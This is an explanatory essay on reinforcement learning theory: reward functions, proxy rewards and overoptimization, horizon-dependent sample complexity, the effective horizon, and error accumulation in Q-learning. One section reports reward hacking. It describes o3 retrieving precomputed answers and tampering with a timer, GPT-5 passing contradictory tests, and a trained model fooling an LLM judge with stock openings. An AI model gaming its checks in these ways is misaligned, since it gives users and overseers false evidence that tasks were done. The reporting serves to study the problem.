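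Another of their theorems, which matters more for open-ended goals, is that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face, like a shop owner setting goals for next year, may therefore be unable to write down the right reward, even for a task she understands perfectly.

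### The price of a larger state

Supporters of the reward hypothesis have a good answer to the two-room problem. If the robot remembers which way it went, the second room becomes two states, "second room after left" and "second room after right". The designer can then give a reward of 1 for repeating the earlier direction. Bowling and colleagues note that a simple change to the state resolves examples of this kind.

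The two-room task requires remembering only one fact, but being fair to 100 customers could require the shop to remember whether each has had a free repair, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. If the designer doesn't know which facts will matter, the only safe choice is to remember everything. Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on whole histories suffer from the curse of dimensionality as those histories grow. Bowling and colleagues add that a limited agent or observer may not be able to compute such rewards.

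Language-model agents already use all the text so far as their state. They handle the two-room task easily, but they almost never encounter the same state twice.

Another repair is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. In the two rooms, ignoring discounting, the designer could keep two scores. The first gives a point for going right in the first room and a point for going left in the second. The second gives points for the opposite choices. A robot that goes the same way twice gets 1 on both scores, and one that doesn't gets 2 on one and 0 on the other. The rule "at least 1 on both" allows exactly the policies the designer wants. But an agent with two scores can no longer just pick the action with the highest value, and the ordinary Bellman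 equation relies on being able to do so.

### Goals that resist a single scale

Some critics reject the axioms themselves. One axiom, completeness, requires a person to be able to compare any two options. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. An extra £50 in salary would settle the choice between two jobs for someone who is indifferent, but probably not for someone who can't compare a job near her family with one she has always wanted.

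An agent has to act even when its values are incomparable, so its choice may be arbitrary and not reveal a preference. A reward function based on that choice would still encode it as something the designer wants, and the agent would optimise for it as strongly as for everything else.

Goals with limits can violate the other axioms, such as independence. Suppose the shop owner wants as much profit as possible, provided that her expected safety score isn't negative. Plan A gives a profit of 1 and a safety score of 0. Plan B gives a profit of 5 and a safety score of −1, so she prefers A. Plan C gives no profit and a safety score of +1. A coin toss between A and C has an expected profit of 0.5, while one between B and C has an expected profit of 2.5 and an expected safety score of 0. She prefers the toss between B and C even though she prefers A to B, which violates independence. Bowling and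 colleagues use a similar example to show why constrained goals can't in general be reduced to one reward.

The example arguably counts against the owner's rule rather than the axiom. Half the time, the toss she prefers leads to the unsafe repairs she had just rejected, and a good average doesn't help a customer whose brakes fail. She could instead refuse every plan that carries a chance of a fatal accident, however large the profit. But that would violate continuity, and she would have to close the shop, since no repair is perfectly safe. In practice she accepts some small risk, as the axioms require, though she can't easily say how small.

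The five axioms therefore exclude fewer sensible goals than critics suggest, if the state is large enough. But the proof that a reward function exists doesn't provide a practical way to compute it for a goal like a good repair shop.

### Rewards for tasks without a score

Michael Littman and colleagues observed that even in a kitchen, it is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Developers who train language models use several substitutes for a score.

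A preference model learns from people's comparisons. Raters see two answers and choose the better one, and a network learns a score r such that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a reward model in which an answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred 73% of the time. The model places every answer on one scale, so it assumes the completeness that Chang questions.

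A rubric divides quality into criteria. For HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI published in May 2025, 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points. Developers can also ask a language model to judge the whole answer, with or without a reference answer, or they can reward the parts of a task that a program can check. The payroll agent might get points if the software tests pass and last month's totals are correct, although neither check measures whether other programmers can understand its changes.

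All of these are proxies, which agree with what the designer wants on ordinary answers but not on every possible answer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens as optimisation gets stronger in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then generated n answers, picked the one the proxy liked best and checked its true score, which followed the curve

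true score = d (α − β d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best of 10 answers has a true score of 0.83 and the best of 148 has 1.00, but the best of 10,000 has only 0.81. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score wouldn't notice the decline.

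This experiment involved no Bellman equation and no multi-step planning. Any method that searches hard for a high score, including critic-free training and picking the best of many answers, can exploit flaws in that score. The objection therefore applies to reward maximisation in general, not only to value functions.

### How often agents exploit the score

METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on its tests, which is known as reward hacking. METR found this in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, and in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned that answer and interfered with the timer. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the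 user's intentions, it answered no all ten times. The model could apparently identify what the user wanted but still pursued the score.

*ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without anyone having to read the attempts. It changes the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An honest agent must fail these tests, so any pass means the agent cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of the tasks drawn from real software projects. This does not estimate how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

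Model judges can be even easier to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which a language model judged whether answers matched a reference answer. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge often marked correct.

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to exploit its score. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a loophole at each step, it has about a 10% chance of finding one in 100 steps and a 63% chance in 1,000. METR found that o3 exploited its score more often in RE-Bench than in HCAST, and suspected this was because o3 had access to the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which revealed what to exploit. Task length could also explain the difference, since people need about eight hours for a RE-Bench task and often much less for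 one in HCAST.

The grid experiment in the MONA study is a cleaner test of whether longer horizons cause cheating, because the task stayed the same while the agent optimised over more steps. The agent cheated more often as the number of steps grew, but the task was tiny and had one obvious way to cheat. To find out whether length itself makes language-model agents cheat more, researchers would have to compare tasks lasting minutes, hours and days in which the scoring was equally visible and equally easy to exploit.

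## Whether longer horizons make the problem harder in principle

Even if the agent can see the whole state and its score can't be exploited, a task of a million decisions might still be harder to learn than a task of ten. Theorists have proved that the extra length can add almost no difficulty, and also that every extra step can multiply the difficulty. Both results hold because they make different assumptions about how many states and actions there are and what the agent knows about them.

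### The Jiang–Agarwal conjecture

In *Open Problem* (2018), Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal noted that researchers saw tasks with long horizons as very hard, even though the best guarantees for learning algorithms hardly depended on the horizon. They suspected that the guarantees did not reflect the difficulty because of a technical assumption.

To compare long and short tasks fairly, theorists put the tasks' rewards on the same scale. Most had assumed that an agent making H decisions gets at most 1/H points for each. This caps the total at 1, but it also rules out tasks with one big reward at the end. Jiang and Agarwal proposed capping only the total, so that a win after a thousand moves could earn 1 point. They conjectured that the number of episodes an agent needs would then grow polynomially with H, even if the number of states and actions stayed fixed.

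Ruosong Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020 with an algorithm whose number of episodes grows only with the cube of log H. Lengthening a task from 1,000 steps to a million doubles log H, so the number of episodes rises eightfold. Li, Wang and Yang (2021) then removed the horizon from the bound altogether in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*.

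This makes sense because a longer episode contains more experience. In 30 days, the cyclist can see what a ride does to a sound bicycle at most 15 times. In 3,000 days, she can see it up to 1,500 times, but she still has only three states to learn about.

But Li and colleagues note that every algorithm needs a number of steps at least proportional to H. If each episode lasts ten years, an agent that needs 600 episodes will take 6,000 years unless it can run many at once.

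### How the proofs remove the horizon

Wang and colleagues started from a finite list of possible environments, made by rounding every transition probability and reward to a grid so fine that the rounding errors stay small even after H steps. Each environment on the list has its own optimal policy, and at least one of these policies is nearly optimal in the real environment. The agent can use the same experience to evaluate many policies at once, so the number of episodes it needs depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies. A longer horizon requires a finer grid and a much longer list, but the logarithm of the list's length grows only with log H.

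Li and colleagues avoid this by using stationary policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. With S states and A actions, there are Aˢ such policies, however long the task is. Their agent tries them all to collect data. But the best policy for a task with a fixed end is often not stationary. For example, the cyclist should service a worn bicycle on most days but ride it on the last one. Li and colleagues compared the task with a discounted one to prove that stationary policies still visit the important states often enough for the agent to learn about them.

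Trying every stationary policy takes a huge number of episodes if there are many states. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, found a way to collect the data in fewer episodes. Their agent explores one state-action pair at a time. In each episode, it follows one policy to reach the state, then switches to a second that tries the action there as often as possible.

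The table compares the number of episodes needed to get within ε = 0.1 of the best possible return. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and it sets the exponent in Li and colleagues' bound to exactly S.

| Result | Depends on H? | 3 states, 2 actions | 100 states, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any algorithm: SA/ε² | No | 600 | 100,000 |
| Zhang, Ji and Du's earlier algorithm: SA/ε² + S²A/ε | Only through log H | 780 | 1.1 million |
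| Li and colleagues: (SA)ˢ/ε⁵ | No | 22 million | 10³⁰⁵ |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022: S⁹A³/ε² | No | 16 million | 10²³ |

With 100 states, removing the remaining dependence on the horizon H therefore gives a worse guarantee than the earlier algorithm's, unless the latter's powers of log H come to about 10¹⁷, which would require an unrealistically long task.

### Where these assumptions hold

The favourable results apply well to a task like maintaining a fleet of identical lifts. A lift can be in one of a few conditions, the same things wear it out every year, and engineers can observe thousands of lifts. The results apply much less well to open-ended goals.

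The main problem is the curse of dimensionality, because even the minimum in the table grows in proportion to the number of states. If the state is everything that has happened so far, as it is for a language-model agent, the number of states grows with the horizon. With two choices per step, there are 2ᴴ possible histories, so a bound that is polynomial in the number of states is exponential in H.

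The theorems also assume that the rules stay the same throughout an episode. If the transition probabilities can differ at every step, what the agent learns at step 10 doesn't help it at step 500. Zhang and colleagues note that the regret (the total reward lost while learning) must then include a factor of √H, so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to H. Most real tasks are somewhere in between. For example, a company's circumstances change between its first year and its tenth, but its customers dislike waiting in both.

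### A guarantee that allows more than the maximum loss

An agent with too many states for a table has to approximate their values, and the standard guarantee for doing this gets worse very quickly as the horizon grows. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each sweep of value iteration adds an error of up to ε to the value of any state. A sweep also shrinks the old errors by a factor of γ, so after many sweeps the error is at most

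ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

The agent then chooses the action that looks best. It might undervalue the best action by γε/(1−γ) and overvalue another by the same amount, so a single choice can cost it 2γε/(1−γ). In the worst case it makes such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by another 1/(1−γ):

loss ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)²

| γ | Greatest possible value | Loss allowed with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
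| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19,980 |

At γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 198 points, but the agent can't lose more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 point, the error per sweep would have to be at most about 0.00005.

The bound assumes the most harmful pattern of errors. If a network overestimates every state by 1 point, the ranking of the actions doesn't change and the agent loses nothing. The agent would lose as much as the bound allows only if the errors favoured a bad action at nearly every step. Experiments are needed to find out how errors grow in real neural networks.

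### Knowing the form of Q isn't enough

One might hope to avoid these errors by finding a good description of each state and action. Suppose the optimal action value is exactly a weighted sum of d known features:

Q∗(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

The features φ might include a shop's stock and its bank balance. The planner knows all the features and can query a simulator, but it doesn't know the d weights θ. If it could look up Q∗ for d suitable state-action pairs, it could find the weights by solving d linear equations. But a simulator gives only the reward and the next state.

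Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that this difference can be very costly. Any planner that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy needs, in the worst case, at least

min( e^Ω(d), Ω(2ᴴ) )

queries. (Ω means "at least in proportion to".) The number is therefore exponential in the number of features or in the horizon, whichever gives the smaller result.

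A simplified version of their construction is a game with keys. A player walks down a corridor with 30 locked doors, carrying an enormous number of keys. The same key is right for every door. If he uses it at the first door, he wins 1 point and the game ends. At the second door it wins half a point, at the third a quarter, and so on. A wrong key wins nothing and takes him to the next door, except at the last door, where it has a tiny chance of winning a point. That chance depends on how similar its shape is to the right key's.

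The features are the measurements of each key. Weisz and colleagues choose them so that any two keys are almost unrelated, like arrows at nearly right angles. In d dimensions, only d arrows can all be at exactly right angles to each other, but exponentially many can be nearly so. The player therefore learns almost nothing about the other keys by ruling one out.

The player could try the keys one by one, but their number is exponential in d. He could instead play to the last door many times and use the occasional wins to work out the right key's shape. But the chance of winning halves at every door, so a wrong key at the thirtieth door wins less than once in 500 million games. Learning the shape this way is hopeless, even though using the right key at once is worth twice as much as any other first choice.

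The result requires both randomness and a huge number of actions. Weisz and colleagues contrast it with an earlier theorem showing that, in environments without randomness, a planner with such features makes at most d wrong choices, however many episodes it plays. In their construction, only the last reward is random.

Long-horizon planning is also easier when there are few actions. In *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability of the Optimal State-value Function*, Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021) assume that the state value V∗, rather than Q∗, is a weighted sum of features. Their algorithm gets within δ of the best return with a number of queries polynomial in (dH/δ)ᴬ. With four actions (A), 100 features (d), 100 steps (H) and δ = 0.1, that expression is 10²⁰. This is far too many to be practical, but for a fixed number of actions, the number of queries grows only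 polynomially with the horizon.

An agent that writes sentences also has an enormous number of actions. Unlike the player with the keys, though, it can learn about many actions by trying one, because two replies that mean nearly the same thing usually have nearly the same effect. The theorem shows that good features alone can't guarantee efficient planning, but its hardest case is not much like writing an email.

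### Search that ignores the number of states

A planner with a simulator can also work without features. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the computation required need not depend on the number of states. Starting from the present state, their planner uses the simulator to sample a few random outcomes of each action. It repeats this from each outcome, down to a fixed depth. It then works backwards, averaging over the outcomes of each action and taking the best action at each point.

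This works for the same reason an opinion poll does. A sample of a thousand voters is about as accurate for a country as for a city. Similarly, a few random outcomes can be enough to estimate the value of an action with billions of possible outcomes.

The running time depends on the depth instead. With A actions, C samples of each and depth D, the planner needs about (AC)ᴰ calls to the simulator. With 10 actions, 10 samples of each and depth 10, this comes to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, calls. At a billion calls per second, one decision would take over 3,000 years.

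Even if a planner looks 10 steps ahead, at γ = 0.9 the rewards after the tenth step can still make up 35% of the total. To reduce that share to 1%, the planner would have to look 44 steps ahead, which takes about 10⁸⁸ calls. At γ = 0.99, it would have to look 459 steps ahead, which takes 10⁹¹⁸ calls. Value iteration needs only 459 sweeps in that case, but every sweep covers all the states. Without further assumptions about the problem, a planner can avoid computation that grows with the number of states or computation that grows exponentially with depth, but not both.

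AlphaZero's search saves work by concentrating on promising moves. It developed from UCT, an algorithm Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. UCT picks moves by a similar score but without neural networks. Coquelin and Munos (2007) showed in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* that, in the worst case, UCT is much slower than trying everything.

The example resembles a motorway with ten exits. The first exit leads to a hotel worth 0.9 points, the second to one worth 0.8, and so on, until the tenth leads to nothing. The best hotel, worth 1 point, is at the end of the road, but driving on looks worse and worse until then. Because UCT rarely tries options that look worse, it drives past the first exit in only about log n of n simulations. About log log n of those also pass the second exit, and each further exit takes another logarithm of the count.

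The number of simulations UCT needs to find the best hotel therefore grows like a tower of exponentials. With D levels, the bound is

exp(exp(… exp(1) …)), with D−1 exponentials

Three exponentials give about 3.8 million, and four give a number with over 1.6 million digits. These figures leave out constants that make the bound much smaller for short trees, but it still grows very fast. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) extends this kind of result to AlphaGo's search.

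Yet AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with a limited number of simulations per move. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) had already objected that such worst-case results don't explain the success of earlier Go programs. Go positions are seldom like the motorway, because a move that leads to a win usually looks promising before the last moment. In an earlier version of *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos described a similar case, where everything below a certain depth has the same value and UCT does as well as if the tree ended there.

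### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, turned the idea of a shorter, hidden depth into a measure of how hard a task is. They start from a simple procedure. To choose its first action, the agent tries every sequence of k actions m times, each time acting at random afterwards until the episode ends. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return and moves on to the next decision.

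With H decisions and A actions, this takes H² × Aᵏ × m steps. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A m, the cost can also be written as H² × Aᴱ, where

E = the smallest value of k + log_A mₖ over all k

Here E is the effective horizon, and mₖ is the number of random continuations the procedure needs to find an optimal policy at least half the time. For example, if an agent with 4 actions has to look 2 steps ahead and try 64 continuations, E is 2 + 3 = 5. If the task has 100 steps, the procedure takes about 10 million steps. Trying half of all possible sequences of 100 actions would take about 8 × 10⁶¹ steps.

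A quiz shows why E can be short in a long task. A contestant faces up to 20 questions with four choices each, and a wrong answer ends the quiz. She receives her points, one for each correct answer, only when the quiz ends. If she answers the first question correctly and guesses from then on, she averages 1.33 points, but if she answers it wrong, she scores zero. A few attempts are therefore enough to find the right answer to the first question, even though the points come only at the end.

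Now suppose she gets a single point for answering all 20 questions correctly. After a correct first answer, guessing the other 19 succeeds only once in 275 billion attempts, so she almost never sees any sign that the first answer was right. The effective horizon is then about as long as the quiz. The task is therefore hard because a good decision helps only when nearly all the later decisions are good too, not because the reward is delayed.

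### The test on 155 environments

Testing the measure required calculating every value exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables for 155 small, deterministic environments. These came from Atari games, Procgen (computer-generated game levels) and MiniGrid (small grid puzzles), with horizons of 10 to 200 steps. The researchers then trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each environment for five million steps.

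In 104 of the 155 environments, the agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest value under random play, which amounts to one round of policy iteration starting from random behaviour. This was enough in 80 of the 95 environments that PPO solved, but in only 24 of the 60 that it didn't.

The effective horizon also gave better predictions than earlier theories of how many training steps PPO would need. The rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound and 0.69 for the best of the others. The effective horizon's median error was large, a factor of 31, but the worst-case bound's was a factor of 72 billion. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, for example, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ training steps, but both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective horizon there is at most 10.2.

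*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) then added randomness to the same environments by giving each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. Its new algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random, trains a neural network to predict the results of random play, and improves those predictions with at most a few steps of value iteration. SQIRL solved 69 environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

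These results are good evidence that the benchmarks require much less planning than their length suggests. They also make success on long games weaker evidence of long-range planning. OpenAI Five's games lasted 20,000 decisions, but its extra rewards for gold and kills probably made the effective horizon far shorter. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested such rewards in MiniGrid, the effective horizon only roughly predicted the rewards' effect, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

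### Do open-ended tasks have short effective horizons?

Nobody can calculate the effective horizon of running a company, because the calculation requires a complete table of the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues' measure also doesn't account for what an agent can generalise from one state to another, so it may overstate the difficulty of some tasks. But it does suggest looking at whether a good decision still helps if the agent acts imperfectly afterwards.

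Many decisions in a repair shop pass this test. Fixing a customer's brakes well today makes him more likely to return, even if the owner runs the shop badly next month. Other decisions fail it, such as those in developing a new drug, which earns nothing unless the chemistry, the trials and the application for approval all succeed.

How far ahead the farmer must plan when deciding whether to plant apple trees depends on what she assumes she will do later. With good soil and γ = 0.9, an orchard is worth 42.2 points to her and wheat is worth 30. Suppose she assumes that each year she will toss a coin to decide whether to dig up the trees and go back to wheat for good. Planting then looks worth only 19.8 points, because she would probably dig up the trees before they fruited. She would have to consider plans that kept the trees for at least 12 years before planting looked better than wheat. But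 if she assumed only a 2% chance of digging them up each year, planting would look worth 35.8 points, and she could see that it was better than wheat without comparing any long plans.

This is why pretraining might make long tasks much easier. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced random play with pretrained policies in 82 of their environments, and they report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the change in PPO's training time. By their formula, a 50-step task with 10 possible actions per step and only one successful sequence has an effective horizon of about 50 under random play. If the task instead allows some mistakes, and a pretrained agent finishes it 20% of the time after the right action and 10% of the time after a wrong one, even at the hardest step, then the agent needs at most about 830 attempts per action and the effective horizon is below 4.

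That still comes to about 415,000 attempts over the whole task, all from the same starting point, though a neural network that generalised well would need far fewer. An agent in a founder's position would have to make nearly all of them in a simulator or a learned model. Its pretrained habits would also need to be good enough for the task, and no existing measurement shows whether they are for goals that take years.

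## Whether errors in learned values grow with the horizon

An agent that can't make hundreds of thousands of attempts from the same starting point could learn from records instead. For example, Q-learning can in principle use the accounts kept by thousands of repair shops to find a better policy than any of the owners followed. Researchers call this off-policy learning because the experience can come from any policy. The learner can also reuse that experience many times, whereas on-policy methods such as PPO and GRPO need fresh attempts by the current version of the agent.

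In *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), Seohong Park argues that Q-learning can't yet solve tasks that take more than about 100 meaningful decisions, even with more data and computing power, though it can learn a larger number of short tasks. He argues that because each update moves an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate, errors add up as the task gets longer.

Park also points to the method's track record. AlphaZero and MuZero learned board games from final results, and developers train language models mostly with on-policy methods. He asks readers to name a real-world success of one-step TD learning on a similar scale. DQN is an obvious candidate, but its discount horizon was less than seven seconds of play. The track record is weak evidence, though, because developers can easily generate new attempts in games and text and so had little need for off-policy learning.

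### How small errors add up

Suppose a path has 100 signposts, each showing the minutes left to the end. A painter works out the number for each sign by timing the walk to the next sign and adding the number shown there, but makes a small mistake in each sum. The error on the first sign is then the sum of all 100 mistakes.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive the same result for learned values. Take a fixed policy in an environment without randomness, and ignore discounting. Let Qₜ be the estimate at step t and let eₜ be the difference between this estimate and its one-step target:

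eₜ = Qₜ − (rₜ₊₁ + Qₜ₊₁)

The true values satisfy the same equation with no difference at all. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the error in the estimate, εₜ, is

εₜ = eₜ + εₜ₊₁

The same formula applies to εₜ₊₁, and so on to the end of the task, where the agent knows the value exactly. Substituting each one into the last gives

ε₀ = e₀ + e₁ + … + e_{H−1}

Training minimizes the TD loss, which is the average of eₜ², so a loss of 0.01 means that each step is typically off by 0.1. If these errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the value estimate at the start of the task is √(H × loss), or 0.1√H. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 0.1H.

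| Steps in the task (H) | Independent errors | Errors of one sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

The loss is 0.01 in every row, so it gives no warning that the early values are getting worse.

The sum is exact, but how fast it grows depends on the errors. If each value is stored separately and training runs until the values converge, every eₜ is zero. If the errors tend to alternate in sign, their sum can also grow more slowly than the table shows. Neural networks usually leave some error at each step, because they can't fit every value exactly and training stops before they converge.

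Discounting limits the growth by multiplying the error at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.995 and a loss of 0.01, independent errors never add up to more than about 1, and errors of one sign add up to at most 20, the worst case from the theory of value iteration. But a reward 10,000 steps away is then worth about 10⁻²² of its full value, so discounting reduces errors about the distant future only by making the agent nearly ignore it. Park thinks accumulating errors are the main reason researchers almost never set γ above 0.999.

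Accumulated errors do harm only if they change which action looks best. Two actions that lead to the same next state share all the later errors, which cancel when the agent compares them, but two plans of 10,000 steps each may have no errors in common. If each plan's estimate is off by about 10, the estimated difference is off by about 14, so the agent can't reliably pick the better plan unless the true difference is larger than that.

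### Overestimation and the deadly triad

The maximum in the Q-learning target is one source of errors with the same sign. Suppose a state has two actions that are both worth 0 and lead to the same next state. The agent's estimate for each is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is +1 three times out of four and −1 once, so on average it is 0.5 too high. The agent uses the higher estimate in its target for the previous state, where another maximum adds another 0.5 on average. Over 100 steps without discounting, the agent overestimates the first state's value by an average of 50.

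An agent that is still practising can correct some of these errors, because it tries the overrated action and gets less than it expected. An agent that learns only from records may keep overrating an action that nobody in the records took, because it has no data to correct the estimate. Offline methods therefore usually keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour.

In 2010, Hado van Hasselt introduced a partial remedy called double Q-learning. It picks the action with one set of estimates and looks up its value in another, so an overestimate in the first set doesn't also raise the target.

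Bootstrapping can also make values grow without limit when the learner combines it with function approximation and off-policy data. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. In a standard example, a network has a single parameter w and estimates the value of one state as w and the next as 2w. All rewards are zero, so both values should be zero. If the data contain only the step from the first state to the second, each update is

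w ← w + α ( γ × 2w − w )

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates w is about 2,200 times its starting value. Each update moves the first state's value towards its target, but the target depends on the same parameter and moves further in the same direction.

Removing any part of the triad stops the growth. If the values were stored in a table, updating the first state's value wouldn't change the second's. A Monte Carlo target would be the observed return, which is zero. An agent following its own policy would also update the second state, after which the episode ends. That update would multiply w by 0.6, which more than cancels the factor of 1.08 from the first.

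Learned values rarely grow without limit in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported in 2018 that deep Q-networks on Atari games often overestimated values but did not diverge. Developers make training more stable by calculating the training targets with a separate copy of the network that changes slowly, but errors can still add up along a long chain of estimates.

### A billion recorded steps

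*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data would solve the problem, using four simulated robot tasks. In the first, an arm had to move eight cubes to given positions. In the second and third, the arm had to solve puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze.

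Each task's dataset held up to a billion transitions (single steps), about 1,000 times as many as a typical offline dataset. Simple programs generated the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places. Each agent then learned from this data alone to reach any given goal in as few steps as possible.

Park and colleagues removed many of the usual difficulties. The agents received exact positions instead of camera images, and the test goals resembled situations in the data. Standard methods generally improved with more data on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the way the programs generated the data did not cause the failures on the harder versions.

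The table gives final success rates with a billion transitions for the cubes and puzzles and 100 million for the maze. IQL and SAC+BC are standard offline methods that use one-step TD learning. HIQL also learns its values one step at a time, but its policy has two levels.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| IQL | 0% | 19% | 12% | 17% |
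| SAC+BC | 0% | 16% | 16% | 36% |
| Contrastive learning, without TD | 0% | 19% | 12% | 76% |
| SAC+BC with n-step targets | 0% | 71% | 36% | 91% |
| Two-level imitation | 27% | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| HIQL | 22% | 10% | 10% | 76% |
| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | 16% | 98% | 72% | 68% |

The two standard TD methods never passed 20% on the puzzles. Park and colleagues then trained SAC+BC with networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, which took eight days. The larger networks helped on some tasks but didn't come close to solving all of them. They also tried transformers, ten critics instead of two, larger batches, and training for five times as long. Some of these changes helped in the maze, but none worked as well across the tasks as shortening the horizon.

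The simplest way to do that was to replace one-step targets with n-step targets. With networks of the same size, this raised SAC+BC from 16% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze. It made no difference with the cubes, where every single-level method scored zero.

SHARSA, a method that Park and colleagues built for the study, also shortens the policy's task. A high-level policy proposes 32 subgoals that the robot could reach in the next 50 steps (25 in the puzzles). SHARSA picks the one that a value function rates highest, and a low-level policy moves the robot towards it. Both policies are trained by imitation. The value function learns from n-step targets too, so a 4,000-step walk through the maze takes a chain of 80 updates instead of 4,000. Double SHARSA adds a second value function to choose among the low-level actions.

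The two versions of SHARSA were the only methods that scored above 10% on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four. In the larger puzzle, every method always failed to reach the same one of the five test goals. With the cubes, SHARSA scored 36% after learning from 100 million transitions but 21% after a billion. Two-level imitation did better than that, at 27%, so the learned values added nothing there. The results with the cubes depended on splitting up the policy's task, while those in the puzzles and the maze depended more on shortening the chain of value estimates.

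### The combination lock

The robot tasks can't show whether accumulated errors caused the failures, because nobody knows the true values of their states. Park and colleagues therefore built a simple test called the combination lock. It has H states in a row, and in each state one action moves the agent to the next state while the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the end, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left.

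As the locks grew from 256 to 4,096 states, DQN trained with one-step targets got worse faster than DQN trained with 64-step targets. Its value estimates were also much further from the truth, although the two versions had similar TD errors. The value errors were larger for states further from the end, as the sum predicts. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all. Both versions used double Q-learning, so overestimation from taking the maximum probably wasn't the main cause.

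Xu and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the one-step error grew about a thousandfold as the horizon grew from 512 to 4,096 states. For a constant TD loss, the formulas predict that a horizon eight times as long should multiply independent errors by only 2.8 and errors of one sign by only 8. The errors at each step must therefore also have become larger or started to have the same sign. A likely reason is that a million updates weren't enough to carry information back through 4,096 states one state at a time. If so, slow learning explains part of the apparent limit on accuracy.

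### Longer targets and imperfect records

An n-step target shortens the chain from H updates to H/n, but it counts what the recorded person or program did over those n steps, including any mistakes. If a shop owner repaired a customer's brakes well and then closed for a month for no good reason, an n-step target that covers both would make the repair look like a bad decision.

Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula:

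(error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × loss + (1 − 1/n)² H² Ā²

Here Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions, which is zero if they are all as good as the target policy's and negative if they are worse. The first term is the accumulated random error, and the second is the bias from recorded mistakes. For a task of 1,000 steps and a loss of 0.01, the formula gives these errors:

| Steps per target (n) | Perfect records | Each action loses 0.003 on average | Each action loses 0.01 on average |
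|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 9.1 |
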